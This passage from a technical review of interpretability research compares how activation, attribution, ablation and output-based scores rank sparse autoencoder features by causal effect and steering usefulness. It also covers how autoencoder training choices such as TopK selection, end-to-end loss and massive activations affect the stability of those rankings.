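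Zero-ablating one feature moves the hidden state at each token by no more than the feature's maximum activation, which keeps it within the range where attribution was usually adequate. Ablating several features together can move it well beyond that range. For the ten features whose joint removal lowered the probability of "Italian", the summed attributions predicted that the log-probability would rise by 0.316 standard deviations, but it fell by 0.066. Attribution can also have large errors for individual components at ordinary edit sizes. Zhang and Wang describe an attention head in GPT-2 whose effect attribution underestimated by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead of 7th.

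*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) predicts from theory that the effect of steering can rise and then fall as the steering gets stronger, and tests its predictions on eleven language models. Attribution can't predict this reversal, because its estimate of the effect always doubles when the size of the edit doubles.

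## Measured agreement between the scores and causal effects

Picozzi measured a rank correlation of 0.896 between activation and ablation effect in a single autoencoder at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. Picozzi selected 71 features using 18 contexts and tested them on 18 separate clusters of contexts, where 57 of the features fired. Picozzi then set each active feature to zero, one at a time, for a total of 303 ablations, and computed the exact KL divergence of the original next-token distribution from the edited one for each. The two predictors were the feature's activation and the quadratic estimate $\tfrac{1}{2} z_j^2\, d_j^{\mathsf T} G\, d_j$, calculated before the ablation.

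The quadratic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the activation $z_j$. The difference of 0.101 has a 95% interval of 0.069 to 0.136. Squaring positive activations doesn't change their order, so $z_j^2$ at a single token has the same correlation as $z_j$. But the squared-activation score averages $z_j^2$ over a dataset, and Picozzi did not compare that average with a feature's average effect.

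The rank correlation of 0.997 is less surprising than it looks, because the quadratic estimate is an approximation of the divergence it is compared with. Rank correlation is also unaffected by errors that preserve the order, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were 39% too low.

The correlation of 0.896 is based on a single ranking of all 303 ablations, which come from contexts that differ in sensitivity. The correlation among features within one context could therefore be higher or lower.

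### How a high correlation can hide errors at the top

For $n$ items without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \Delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s ranks in the two lists. Every item counts equally, so the top ten have little influence on the total when there are 303. Suppose that a ranking by activation matches the ranking by effect perfectly except for one change:

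| Change to a perfect ranking of 303 ablations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the top 30 | 0.998 |
| Swap ranks 1–10 with ranks 51–60 | 0.989 |
| Swap ranks 1–10 with ranks 151–160 | 0.903 |

In the last row, the ten features whose ablation has the largest effects rank in the middle by activation, yet the correlation is still higher than the one Picozzi measured.

Real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated. As a more typical case, suppose that the logarithms of activation and effect follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a rank correlation of 0.896. About six of the ten largest effects would then be among the ten strongest activations. With the same correlation, choosing the 20 most strongly activated features from 16,000, as in unlearning, would find about nine of the 20 with the largest effects.

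The most strongly activated features are harder to rank because their activations are more alike. In the quadratic estimate, the logarithm of the effect is the logarithm of the squared activation plus the logarithm of the sensitivity, plus a constant. If activation and sensitivity vary independently, in this example sensitivity accounts for about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of the effect, but about two-thirds among the ten strongest activations.

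### Size of effect and precision of effect

Picozzi also tested attribution, using a different set of outcomes. The alternative to attribution was an ablation's predicted effect on a chosen objective divided by its predicted KL divergence. A high ratio means the ablation should change the objective without disturbing much else.

| Measured outcome | Rank correlation with the effect-to-cost ratio | Rank correlation with attribution |
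|---|---|---|
| Share of the probability change that falls on the selected tokens | 0.935 | 0.506 |
| Sign agreement | 0.746 | 0.354 |
| Absolute size of the signed effect | 0.525 | 0.987 |

Each score did best on the kind of outcome it estimates. Suppose that removing feature A changes the log-probability of an answer by 1 with a KL divergence of 0.5, while removing feature B changes it by 0.1 with a KL divergence of 0.001. Attribution ranks A first, but the ratio of log-probability change to KL divergence ranks B first (100 against 2). A would be more useful to someone looking for the features behind an answer, and B to someone trying to adjust the answer with few side effects.

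This experiment covers one layer of one small model, so the exact correlations may not hold for other layers or models. The choice of outcome probably matters there too, because attribution's correlation differed so much between outcomes (0.987 versus 0.506).

### Removing the top features together

Shu and colleagues compared an activation-based score with a gradient-based one by removing features in groups. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies the gradient of the model's own answer by each feature's activation and averages the product over the input tokens. The baseline ranks features by mean activation over the same tokens.

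They used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a passage accompanies each question. The model was the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with an autoencoder at layer 9. Keeping only the questions that the model already answered correctly gave a starting accuracy of 100%. Shu and colleagues then zero-ablated the top features at every token and counted the answers that still matched exactly:

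| Features removed | Exact match, top by mean activation | Exact match, top by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half as many as fire at the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing ten features chosen with the gradient did slightly more damage than removing half of an active set chosen by mean activation. The edited runs replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which drops the error term. Dropping it can't explain the damage, since accuracy stayed at 100% when Shu and colleagues removed only the lowest-ranked feature.

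The two scores were about equally good at identifying unimportant features. Removing the ten lowest-ranked features left exact match at 98.5% when features were ranked by mean activation and 98.1% when they were ranked by the gradient score. But mean activation was much worse at identifying the features that this answer depended on.

Some of the gradient score's advantage among the top-ranked features may come from its sign. Shu and colleagues used the sign to keep only features with a positive influence on the answer, which excludes features whose removal should make the answer *more* likely. Mean activation has no sign, so if five of its top ten features support the answer and five oppose it, the effects of removing all ten partly cancel. Ranking only the positive-influence features by activation would show how much of the gap comes from the sign.

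The filter also affects the bottom of the gradient ranking, which contains features with small positive influences. Features with large negative influences are in neither group, and removing them could change the output considerably.

The experiment did not include the squared-activation score, which might have done better than mean activation, or worse.

In a second experiment, Shu and colleagues tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage. They removed the original question's top features and inserted the other question's top features, with their activations. With ten features, the output matched the other answer 8.0% of the time for the gradient score and 4.6% for mean activation. Using more features lowered both rates, to 3.4% and 0.2% at half the active set. The gradient score was consistently better here, but neither method transferred answers reliably.

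### Input scores and output scores

People often choose a feature for steering by looking at the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues tested whether this text indicates what the feature does to the output. They started with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation to a decoder direction and multiplies the result by the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. This gives each token in the vocabulary a value, and they kept the 20 tokens with the highest values.

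To compute the *input score*, Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each where the activation peaks. The score is the fraction of those tokens that appear in this list. It doesn't depend on how strong the activations are, so it doesn't test the squared-activation score.

The *output score* comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on the prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature there. They find the listed token with the best rank in the output and compute

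$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. The output score is $P$ with the intervention minus $P$ without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, this is close to the rise in its probability.

The feature for "primary", which failed to steer the model usefully, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The feature for "hair", which steered the model successfully, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

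Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, output scores were much higher and input scores were near zero. Features in the middle layers scored low on both.

Few features scored highly on both, and those that did could behave oddly. Steering one whose list began with "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", as if continuing from "contact".

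The pattern in early layers may be partly specific to Gemma. Liu and Deng point out that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to compute output logits. If a feature detects "primary" and its encoder and decoder directions are similar, the word will appear in its logit-lens list whether or not the feature makes the model predict it.

Liu and Deng looked for features whose top tokens form a coherent group, with similar spellings, similar embeddings and scores concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2, such decoder directions were common in early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output embedding matrices, almost no early decoder directions met the criteria, but over half did in the final layer. Encoder directions compared with the input matrix showed the reverse trend. An input score computed with the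 logit lens would therefore probably be low in Llama's early layers, even for a feature that reliably detects one word.

### Gains from filtering on the output score

To test whether the output score predicts how well steering works, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many of the feature's listed tokens appeared in each. The texts contained an average of 0.5–0.6 listed tokens across all features and 1.1–1.4 across features with an output score of at least 0.9. Filtering out features at random instead of by score did not change the average significantly.

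Some of that gain comes from choosing later layers. Features from roughly the last third of each model averaged about 0.8 without filtering. Filtering them by output score again gave averages of 1.1–1.4, so the score is also useful within those layers.

This test partly favours the output score, because the same 20 tokens define both the score and the measure of success. A feature that makes text more polite without favouring particular words could score low on both. Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a steering benchmark that doesn't rely on the token list. In AxBench, another language model judges whether the text expresses a described concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction.

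On AxBench, filtering at an output score of 0.1 raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.293 to 0.546 (86%) at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) at layer 31. Arad and colleagues emphasize a two- to threefold improvement, which comes from comparing their filtered results with the benchmark's published scores for sparse autoencoders. Those published scores were lower than their own unfiltered results.

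The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so the filter picks out the concepts that the autoencoder can steer but doesn't find better features for the rest. Comparing the filtered average with a supervised method's average over every concept therefore favours the autoencoder.

Using a single neutral prompt is another weakness. A feature that makes "s" more likely after an apostrophe may do nothing after "In my experience,". Repeating the test on several prompts would reduce this problem but take more computation. Even with one prompt, Arad and colleagues needed an average of six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, or about 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,000 features.

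The weights alone can provide some of the same information. For each of several layers, Liu and Deng zero-ablated 100 features whose decoder directions point to a coherent group of tokens. They measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token on the prompt that activated the feature most strongly. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features with matched norms that fired at the same position.

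These numbers show that the logit lens can predict *which* token a feature affects, but not that the comparison features are unimportant, because Liu and Deng measured their effects on another feature's token. If activations differed within the pairs, the chosen prompts may also have made the edits to the flagged features larger.

A feature can also affect the output by changing where later tokens direct their attention. Liu and Deng used the next layer's weights to find features that strongly influence what a token attends to. Ablating these features changed the relevant head's attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating matched features. For features that influence how much attention a token receives, the median was 9 to 37 times as much. The output score could miss both kinds of feature because their decoder directions need not promote any recognisable group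 of tokens.

### Features that steer without firing

Steering can work even with a feature that never fires on the text. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how this can happen in a toy model that compresses 32 known properties into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well.

Some pairs of properties point in opposite directions, so an autoencoder can reconstruct both with one decoder direction. Feature activations can't be negative, so the feature fires for only one of the two properties, and ablating it has exactly zero effect for the other. But moving the hidden state backwards along the direction raised the output for the property that doesn't activate the feature, by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

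In this case, squared activation correctly predicts the effect of ablation, since both are zero, but it gives the wrong impression about steering. Bal set out to test a different score, the cosine similarity between a decoder direction and the true property. A high cosine similarity gives the wrong impression about ablation instead.

Bal's figure for this problem, up to 77% of recovered features, is too high. It comes from 17 of 22 matched pairs in a deliberately poor autoencoder, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing the usual cosine threshold of 0.90. In a rerun, 3 of 18 recovered features never fired for their property in the poor autoencoder, compared with 2 of 22 in a good one. A test of 83 concepts in GPT-2 small recovered seven at a looser threshold, and one of those never fired. Seven is too few to estimate a rate for real models.

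In a larger example, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered features to make models refuse harmful requests in *Look Before You Steer*. For each feature, they looked for the smallest steering coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 prompts. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 59 of their 75 features never fired on a reference set of 99 prompts, so any activation-based score computed on those prompts would be zero for all 59. Steering reached the ten-point threshold for 73 of the 75 features, including at least 57 of the 59 that never fired.

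The controls did not include steering along random directions, so some of the extra refusals may result from the size of the edit. The keyword-based classifier also missed over 40% of the refusals in a check against an independent judge.

Khan and colleagues' own predictor uses only the decoder and is a feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. In that same layer, its rank correlation with the required coefficient was −0.546, so features in crowded regions tended to need less steering. One likely reason is that pushing along a feature's direction also pushes along its neighbours' directions. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

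The correlation varied a lot between models and layers. In Gemma-2-2B it was −0.288 at layer 20, −0.512 at layer 22 and indistinguishable from zero at layer 24. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about −0.2, and in Qwen3-8B it was near zero among features that reached the threshold. Predictions of the actual coefficient were poor in every case.

Khan and colleagues had already filtered the features by activation contrast and by whether steering changed the output distribution. Their result is about ranking the features that passed both tests, and it doesn't show that decoder geometry can replace those tests.

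### Selective features that steer poorly

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents and measured activation and steering separately. Each agent had to find a feature for a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, among 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B. The selectivity score measures how well the feature's activation separates texts about the concept from other texts. The steering score measures how much steering with the feature increases the concept's presence in generated text over the higher of two baselines, no steering and steering in a random direction.

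Over 20 concepts, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for selectivity, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best steering score from an agent was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents came much closer to the experts on selectivity, though the raw numbers aren't comparable because the two scales measure different things. Even the experts' features, which separated the texts almost perfectly, steered better for some concepts than others.

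The feature chosen by the agent GPT-5.6 Sol and the one chosen by the expert both separated Portuguese from other text perfectly. On Portuguese sentences, the agent's feature fired about a quarter to a half as strongly as the expert's, but it steered slightly better (88.8 against 85.0). Ranking the two by squared activation would have put the expert's feature far ahead. The edits weren't equal in size, however, because Tan and colleagues calibrated the steering strength separately for each agent's feature and kept it fixed for the expert's.

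Steering strength and output quality can also conflict. For property listings, one agent accepted a less selective feature than two others did. That feature produced more listing-like text, but the share of degenerate outputs rose from 32.5% to 52.5%. It would rank higher if features were ranked by steering effect alone.

### Activation contrasts for steering with many features

The evidence on steering favours activation-based scores more when the method uses many features at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four ways of ranking features by how their activations differ between desired and undesired outputs. They then combined the selected features' decoder directions, weighted by the features' mean activations, into one steering vector.

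One of the rankings uses the difference in mean activation. On a task of making Llama-2-7B's text less toxic, it raised the success rate from 62.8% to 80.8%, while steering with a linear probe reached 71.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same ranking raised the success rate from 62.5% to 73.8%, compared with 63.5% for the probe.

Adding features improved steering only up to a point. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from 100 to 1,500, success levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

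This is good evidence that the top 100 isn't the best set, but weaker evidence against the score. If the features at ranks 51 to 150 were equally useful, about half of the random sets would outperform the top 100 by chance. Every set also included the top 50 features, so the experiment doesn't test whether those features belong in the set.

Liu and colleagues also selected features whose decoder directions resemble those of the highest-ranked ones. When several features represent the same concept, some may get low scores despite having similar directions. Adding these features raised success on the toxicity task from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, but made almost no difference in Gemma-2-2B when features were ranked by mean difference.

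### Where activation agrees with the effect

Much of the disagreement between these results is due to the kind of edit. The estimated effect of ablating a feature depends on its activation, while the estimated effect of steering with it does not. This fits the high correlation in Picozzi's ablations and the successful steering with features that never fired. Activation contrasts can still identify a relevant concept for steering, but how strongly a feature responds does not reliably predict how well steering with it will work.

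Large edits also make gradients less reliable, as Guo and colleagues found when they increased the steering strength. Arad and colleagues run the model with a large edit instead of relying on the gradient at the original hidden state. Their output score should therefore be more informative about strong steering than about ablation, although it still depends on one prompt.

The measured agreement also depends on the output measure. Picozzi's KL divergence counts changes to every token, while Shu and colleagues' experiment concerns one answer to one question. A feature with a high mean activation may affect other words or support a different answer.

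The effect of depth is harder to isolate. Picozzi worked halfway through a small model, while Shu and colleagues worked near the start of a much larger one, using a different task and removing features in groups. Their results therefore can't show whether activation becomes a better guide to causal effects in later layers. In the study by Khan and colleagues, edit size changed along with depth. They attribute the failure at Gemma-2-2B's layer 24 to hidden states about 2.5 times as long as those at layer 22, which made the same coefficients produce larger edits.

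Activation did well at ranking a mixed set of single ablations by KL divergence and at identifying features that were safe to ignore on a given text. It was less dependable for picking the few features with the largest effects. Under the bell-curve assumption, though, the 30 most strongly activating features in a set of 303 would include about nine of the ten with the largest effects. Ablating only those 30 would find most of the largest effects with a tenth of the forward passes needed to ablate all 303.

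## How autoencoder training affects the rankings

A score can rank only the features that an autoencoder has learned. If the autoencoder has no feature for some property of the text, that property's contribution to the hidden state stays in the error term and doesn't appear in any ranking.

Standard training selects features by how much they reduce reconstruction error. Suppose an autoencoder has room for one more feature, and two unlearned properties each occur on 1% of tokens. Property A moves the hidden state by 10 in a direction where the output's sensitivity is 0.001. Property B moves it by 1 in a direction where the sensitivity is 0.5. Leaving out A adds 1 to the average squared error, compared with 0.01 for B, so training favours A. But by the quadratic estimate, B's average effect on the output is five times as large (0.0025 against 0.0005).

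Distances in real hidden states can be about as misleading. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) made random changes to GPT-2's hidden states and found only a weak correlation between the length of a change and its effect on the next-token loss. The effect could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on the direction of the change. A gradient estimate generally predicted the effect better, especially for small changes and in later layers.

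### Choosing the active features with gradients

Olmo and colleagues therefore bring the gradient into training. They start from a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest encoder values at each token as activations and sets all others to zero. Their version changes how it picks the $k$ features:

1. The encoder computes a value $a_j$ for every feature.
2. A forward and a backward pass through the language model give the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss with respect to the hidden state.
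3. Multiplying $g$ by the decoder matrix gives the slope $d_j \cdot g$ along each feature's direction.
4. Each feature gets the selection value $a_j\,(1 + \beta\,|d_j \cdot g|)$, and the $k$ features with the highest selection values stay active.
5. These features keep their original $a_j$ as activations. The decoder reconstructs the hidden state from them, and training reduces the ordinary squared error.

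The loss still contains no term for the output, but each token trains only the active features, so features with steep slopes get more of the training. Average slopes along the learned directions were only 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁵, so with $\beta = 10^5$ an average slope multiplies the selection value by three or four. A feature with $a_j = 1$ and a slope of 5 × 10⁻⁵ gets a selection value of 6, which is higher than that of a feature with $a_j = 3$ and zero slope.

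At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 32 active features per token, gradient-aware training reduced the share of features that never fired in a test from 43% to 34%. Reconstruction error was about the same as for a plain TopK autoencoder, and the model's loss rose slightly less when the reconstruction replaced the hidden state. The clearest gain was in steering, where the tokens that a feature's direction promotes most gained over five times as much probability on average as with the plain autoencoder, and other tokens gained less. At one steering strength, the most effective features worked about equally well in both autoencoders, and the gradient-aware one did better because fewer of its features failed to promote their tokens. Human raters found the two sets of features similarly interpretable.

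This is decent evidence that gradients help an autoencoder learn directions that affect the output, but the steering test would miss features that do something other than promote particular tokens. The method also relies on local slopes, and Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that the output may barely respond to small changes around a hidden state but still respond to larger ones.

With gradient-aware training, whether a feature is active also depends on the later layers and on the next token in the text, so its squared-activation score is no longer independent of the output. Computing the score also requires a backward pass, which removes much of its advantage in compute.

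### Training on the model's output

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) train autoencoders to preserve the language model's output. They replace the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and minimise the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions, plus an L1 penalty. The language model's weights stay fixed. A second version also penalises differences between the original and new hidden states at later layers.

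They compared three autoencoders at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raise the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later hidden states | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard autoencoder needed about 2.5 times as many active features as the one trained end-to-end, only on the output. The standard one evidently used much of its capacity to represent structure that matters little for predicting the next token. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard method a larger dictionary or twice the data didn't noticeably narrow the gap.

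Training only on the output doesn't produce a consistent set of features, which is a serious drawback for rankings. When Braun and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, they got quite different features. The reconstructions also led to later hidden states far from the original ones, so the model may have reached similar predictions by a different computation. Adding the later hidden states to the loss largely fixed both problems.

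Even if a dictionary as a whole reproduces the model's output well, a given score can rank some of its features badly. Output-only training doesn't require the reconstruction to be close to the original hidden state, so the model's gradients at the two points may differ. An attribution computed at the original hidden state could then poorly predict the effect of removing a feature from the reconstruction.

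### Correcting the decoder's updates

Picozzi keeps the reconstruction loss $L$ but changes how the decoder learns from it. If the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions, the update is

$$\Delta D \propto -\,\nabla_D L\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z z^{\mathsf T}] + cI\big)^{-1},$$

where $c$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The diagonal of $\mathbb{E}[z z^{\mathsf T}]$ contains the features' squared-activation scores, and the other entries are average products $z_i z_j$. Up to a constant, this is the Fisher information about the decoder weights under the Gaussian reconstruction likelihood. It isn't the output Fisher matrix $G$, which Picozzi uses for predicting the effects of ablations.

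If we ignore the products between features, the correction divides each feature's update by its squared-activation score. This compensates for differences in how often features fire, since a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens tends to get an average gradient one hundredth as large as that of an equally strong feature that fires on 10%.

Picozzi tested the correction by adding known directions to hidden states from Pythia-410M and measuring how closely the learned directions matched them. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.167 to 0.480, and improved in all three pairs of runs. The share of features that fired at least once rose from 21.8% to 62.3%, and the variance explained rose from 53.5% to 62.2%.

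So the correction seems to help an autoencoder use its capacity, but it doesn't favour features that affect the output. Picozzi suggests weighting dictionaries by output sensitivity as future work. For example, training could minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^{\mathsf T} G\,\varepsilon$ instead of the squared length of the error term $\varepsilon$. For small errors, this quantity approximates the KL divergence used in end-to-end training.

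### Massive activations

Before training, Picozzi capped the length of the longest hidden states, which were about 15 times as long as the median. In many language models, early layers produce huge values, called massive activations, at a few tokens, often including the first. These values depend little on the text and attract attention from other tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studies the dominant direction they create, the first principal component (PC1), which accounted for at least 70% of the variance in the middle layers of all ten models.

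When the first principal component (PC1) accounts for nearly all the variance in activations, reconstruction error mostly measures how well the autoencoder reproduces PC1. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. In the autoencoders for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1.

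The TopK loss also doesn't determine which features should reproduce PC1. In the earlier example of cancelling features, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 5, together contribute (8, 0) to the hidden state. Another training run could learn (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), each with an activation of 40, which contribute the same vector. Both solutions use two features and have no error, so their loss is the same. But each feature's squared activation is 64 times as large in the second run. If the output depends only on the second entry of the hidden state, the estimated effect of removing one feature is about 176 times as large.

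The paper calls such partly aligned features "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the features in use, but in the most affected models they filled the top of the ablation ranking. The parts of the tiles outside PC1 seem to cancel one another. For the top 50 features in Qwen-2.5-7B, removing these parts one feature at a time raised the loss by a total of 5.07, but removing them all together raised it by 1.98.

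The bypass, a proposed remedy, subtracts each hidden state's PC1 component before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The language model still receives the massive activations, but the sparse features no longer have to encode them.

### How many of the top 50 features recur

The paper measures stability by comparing autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. It counts a feature as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any direction in the other run's dictionary. Several features may match the same one, and the match need not be in the other run's top 50. A feature ranked 3rd in one run could therefore count as shared even if its match ranks 3,000th in the other.

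The table gives the percentage of each score's top 50 features that are shared, first without the bypass and then with it. The first row covers all features in use.

| Features | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 46.6 → 44.3 | 47.8 → 61.4 | 66.2 → 68.0 | 58.1 → 60.6 |
| Top 50 by zero-ablation | 5.5 → 73.0 | 6.0 → 99.5 | 39.5 → 94.5 | 92.0 → 94.5 |
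| Top 50 by mean-ablation | 4.0 → 71.5 | 6.0 → 99.5 | 39.5 → 93.0 | 95.0 → 94.5 |
| Top 50 by gradient times activation | 12.5 → 83.5 | 0.0 → 94.0 | 17.0 → 93.0 | 16.0 → 46.5 |
| Top 50 by integrated gradients | 7.0 → 82.0 | 0.0 → 96.0 | 11.0 → 96.5 | 31.0 → 88.0 |

(Some of the integrated-gradient runs behind the Qwen and Gemma figures without the bypass failed a convergence check.)

In GPT-2 without the bypass, the 50 features with the largest ablation effects were far less likely to recur than 50 features chosen at random would be. This problem occurs only at the top of the ranking, since 60.1% of the top 300 features were shared, more than in the dictionary as a whole.

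The experiment didn't include a ranking by squared activation. I expect that ranking would have the same problem, since tiles must have large activations to reproduce PC1.

### Wrong scores and changed features

The 5.5% for GPT-2 reflects changes in the features themselves between training runs, which a more accurate score can't prevent. It doesn't mean that zero-ablation misjudges the features, because zero-ablation measures their effects directly, and removing one of these features from that autoencoder raises the loss. Noisy measurement is also an unlikely explanation, since the figure stayed at 5.5% when the ranking used resampled sets of articles.

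A score can also be wrong even if it is stable across training runs. For example, if the output has saturated, gradient times activation will underrate a feature in every run that learns it. Comparing the score with direct ablation in one autoencoder can expose this error, but checking whether the features recur requires a second training run.

In Gemma-2-9B without the bypass, both scores were used to rank the same features, but 92% of the top 50 were shared for zero-ablation and only 16% for gradient times activation. Inaccurate gradients could contribute to this difference, but the scores also treat signs differently. The ablation score is the average rise in loss, so positive and negative effects cancel, while the gradient score adds up absolute attributions over tokens. The two scores could therefore rank different features highly even if the gradient estimates were perfect.

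With the bypass, the figure for gradient times activation was still 46.5%, compared with 88% for integrated gradients. Both methods add up absolute values, so their treatment of signs can't explain the gap. Saturation might explain it, although integrated gradients also differs by moving all the features together.

The type of ablation matters too. One test replaced each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same feature. In GPT-2 without the bypass, the rankings then shared 83% of their top 50 features, probably because tiles fire at similar strengths each time, so swapping their values changes little. The same test gave only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so changing the ablation isn't a general solution.

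A simpler remedy for existing autoencoders is to exclude features from the ranking if their squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. In GPT-2, this raised sharing among the top 50 features to 77.5%, but reduced their average ablation effect from 0.097 to 0.013. When used to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", features chosen this way raised the success rate from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2 and to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B. The new top features are therefore more stable and more useful, though the success rates are still low.

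Changing the training loss also reduces the instability. In the example with two solutions, the activations add up to 10 in one run and 80 in the other, while those of a single feature aligned with PC1 would add up to only 8. An L1 penalty therefore favours the aligned feature. Adding this penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. The paper doesn't include a test of gradient-aware training. That method keeps the TopK limit and the reconstruction loss, so it may have the same instability.

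None of this makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Even with the bypass, only 44–68% of all features recurred.

### Features near the cutoff

The TopK rule is another source of instability. Suppose an autoencoder keeps 16 features, and the 16th and 17th largest encoder values are 2.01 and 2.00. The 16th feature has an activation of 2.01, while the 17th has an activation of zero, so its squared activation and attribution are also zero. A change of 0.02 in either value can swap which of the two features is kept.

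Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often such switches happen. Attribution graphs use gradients to estimate how changing a feature in one layer affects the features in the next, usually with the set of active features held fixed. In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, zero-ablating one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair that used ReLU instead of TopK, they accounted for only 5%.

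Li corrected the graph by adding the estimated changes to all the encoder values and applying the TopK rule again. In one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error for the next layer's activations from 74% of the true change to 12%. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, the corrected ones predicted the effect on subject–verb agreement less accurately, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the uncorrected ones and 0.237 for predicting no effect. The test held the next layer's error term fixed, but when features switch on or off, that term also changes and cancels much of the difference.

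These experiments measure features' effects on other features, so they don't directly test how stable a ranking by effect on the output is. The switching should matter most for rankings based on one prompt, since averaging over many tokens will smooth out much of it.

Li also compared graphs from autoencoders trained with different seeds by writing each direction in the first run as a combination of directions from the second. Using all of the second run's features reproduced 85% of the first run's graph (measured by squared size), but using only its active features reproduced 47%. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of this drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from features that the second run had learned but that narrowly missed being active.

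Only 20% of the decoder directions in one run corresponded to a single direction in the other, and the rest corresponded to combinations of several. A feature with no match at the 0.7 threshold may therefore still be present in the other autoencoder, split among several features that are ranked separately.
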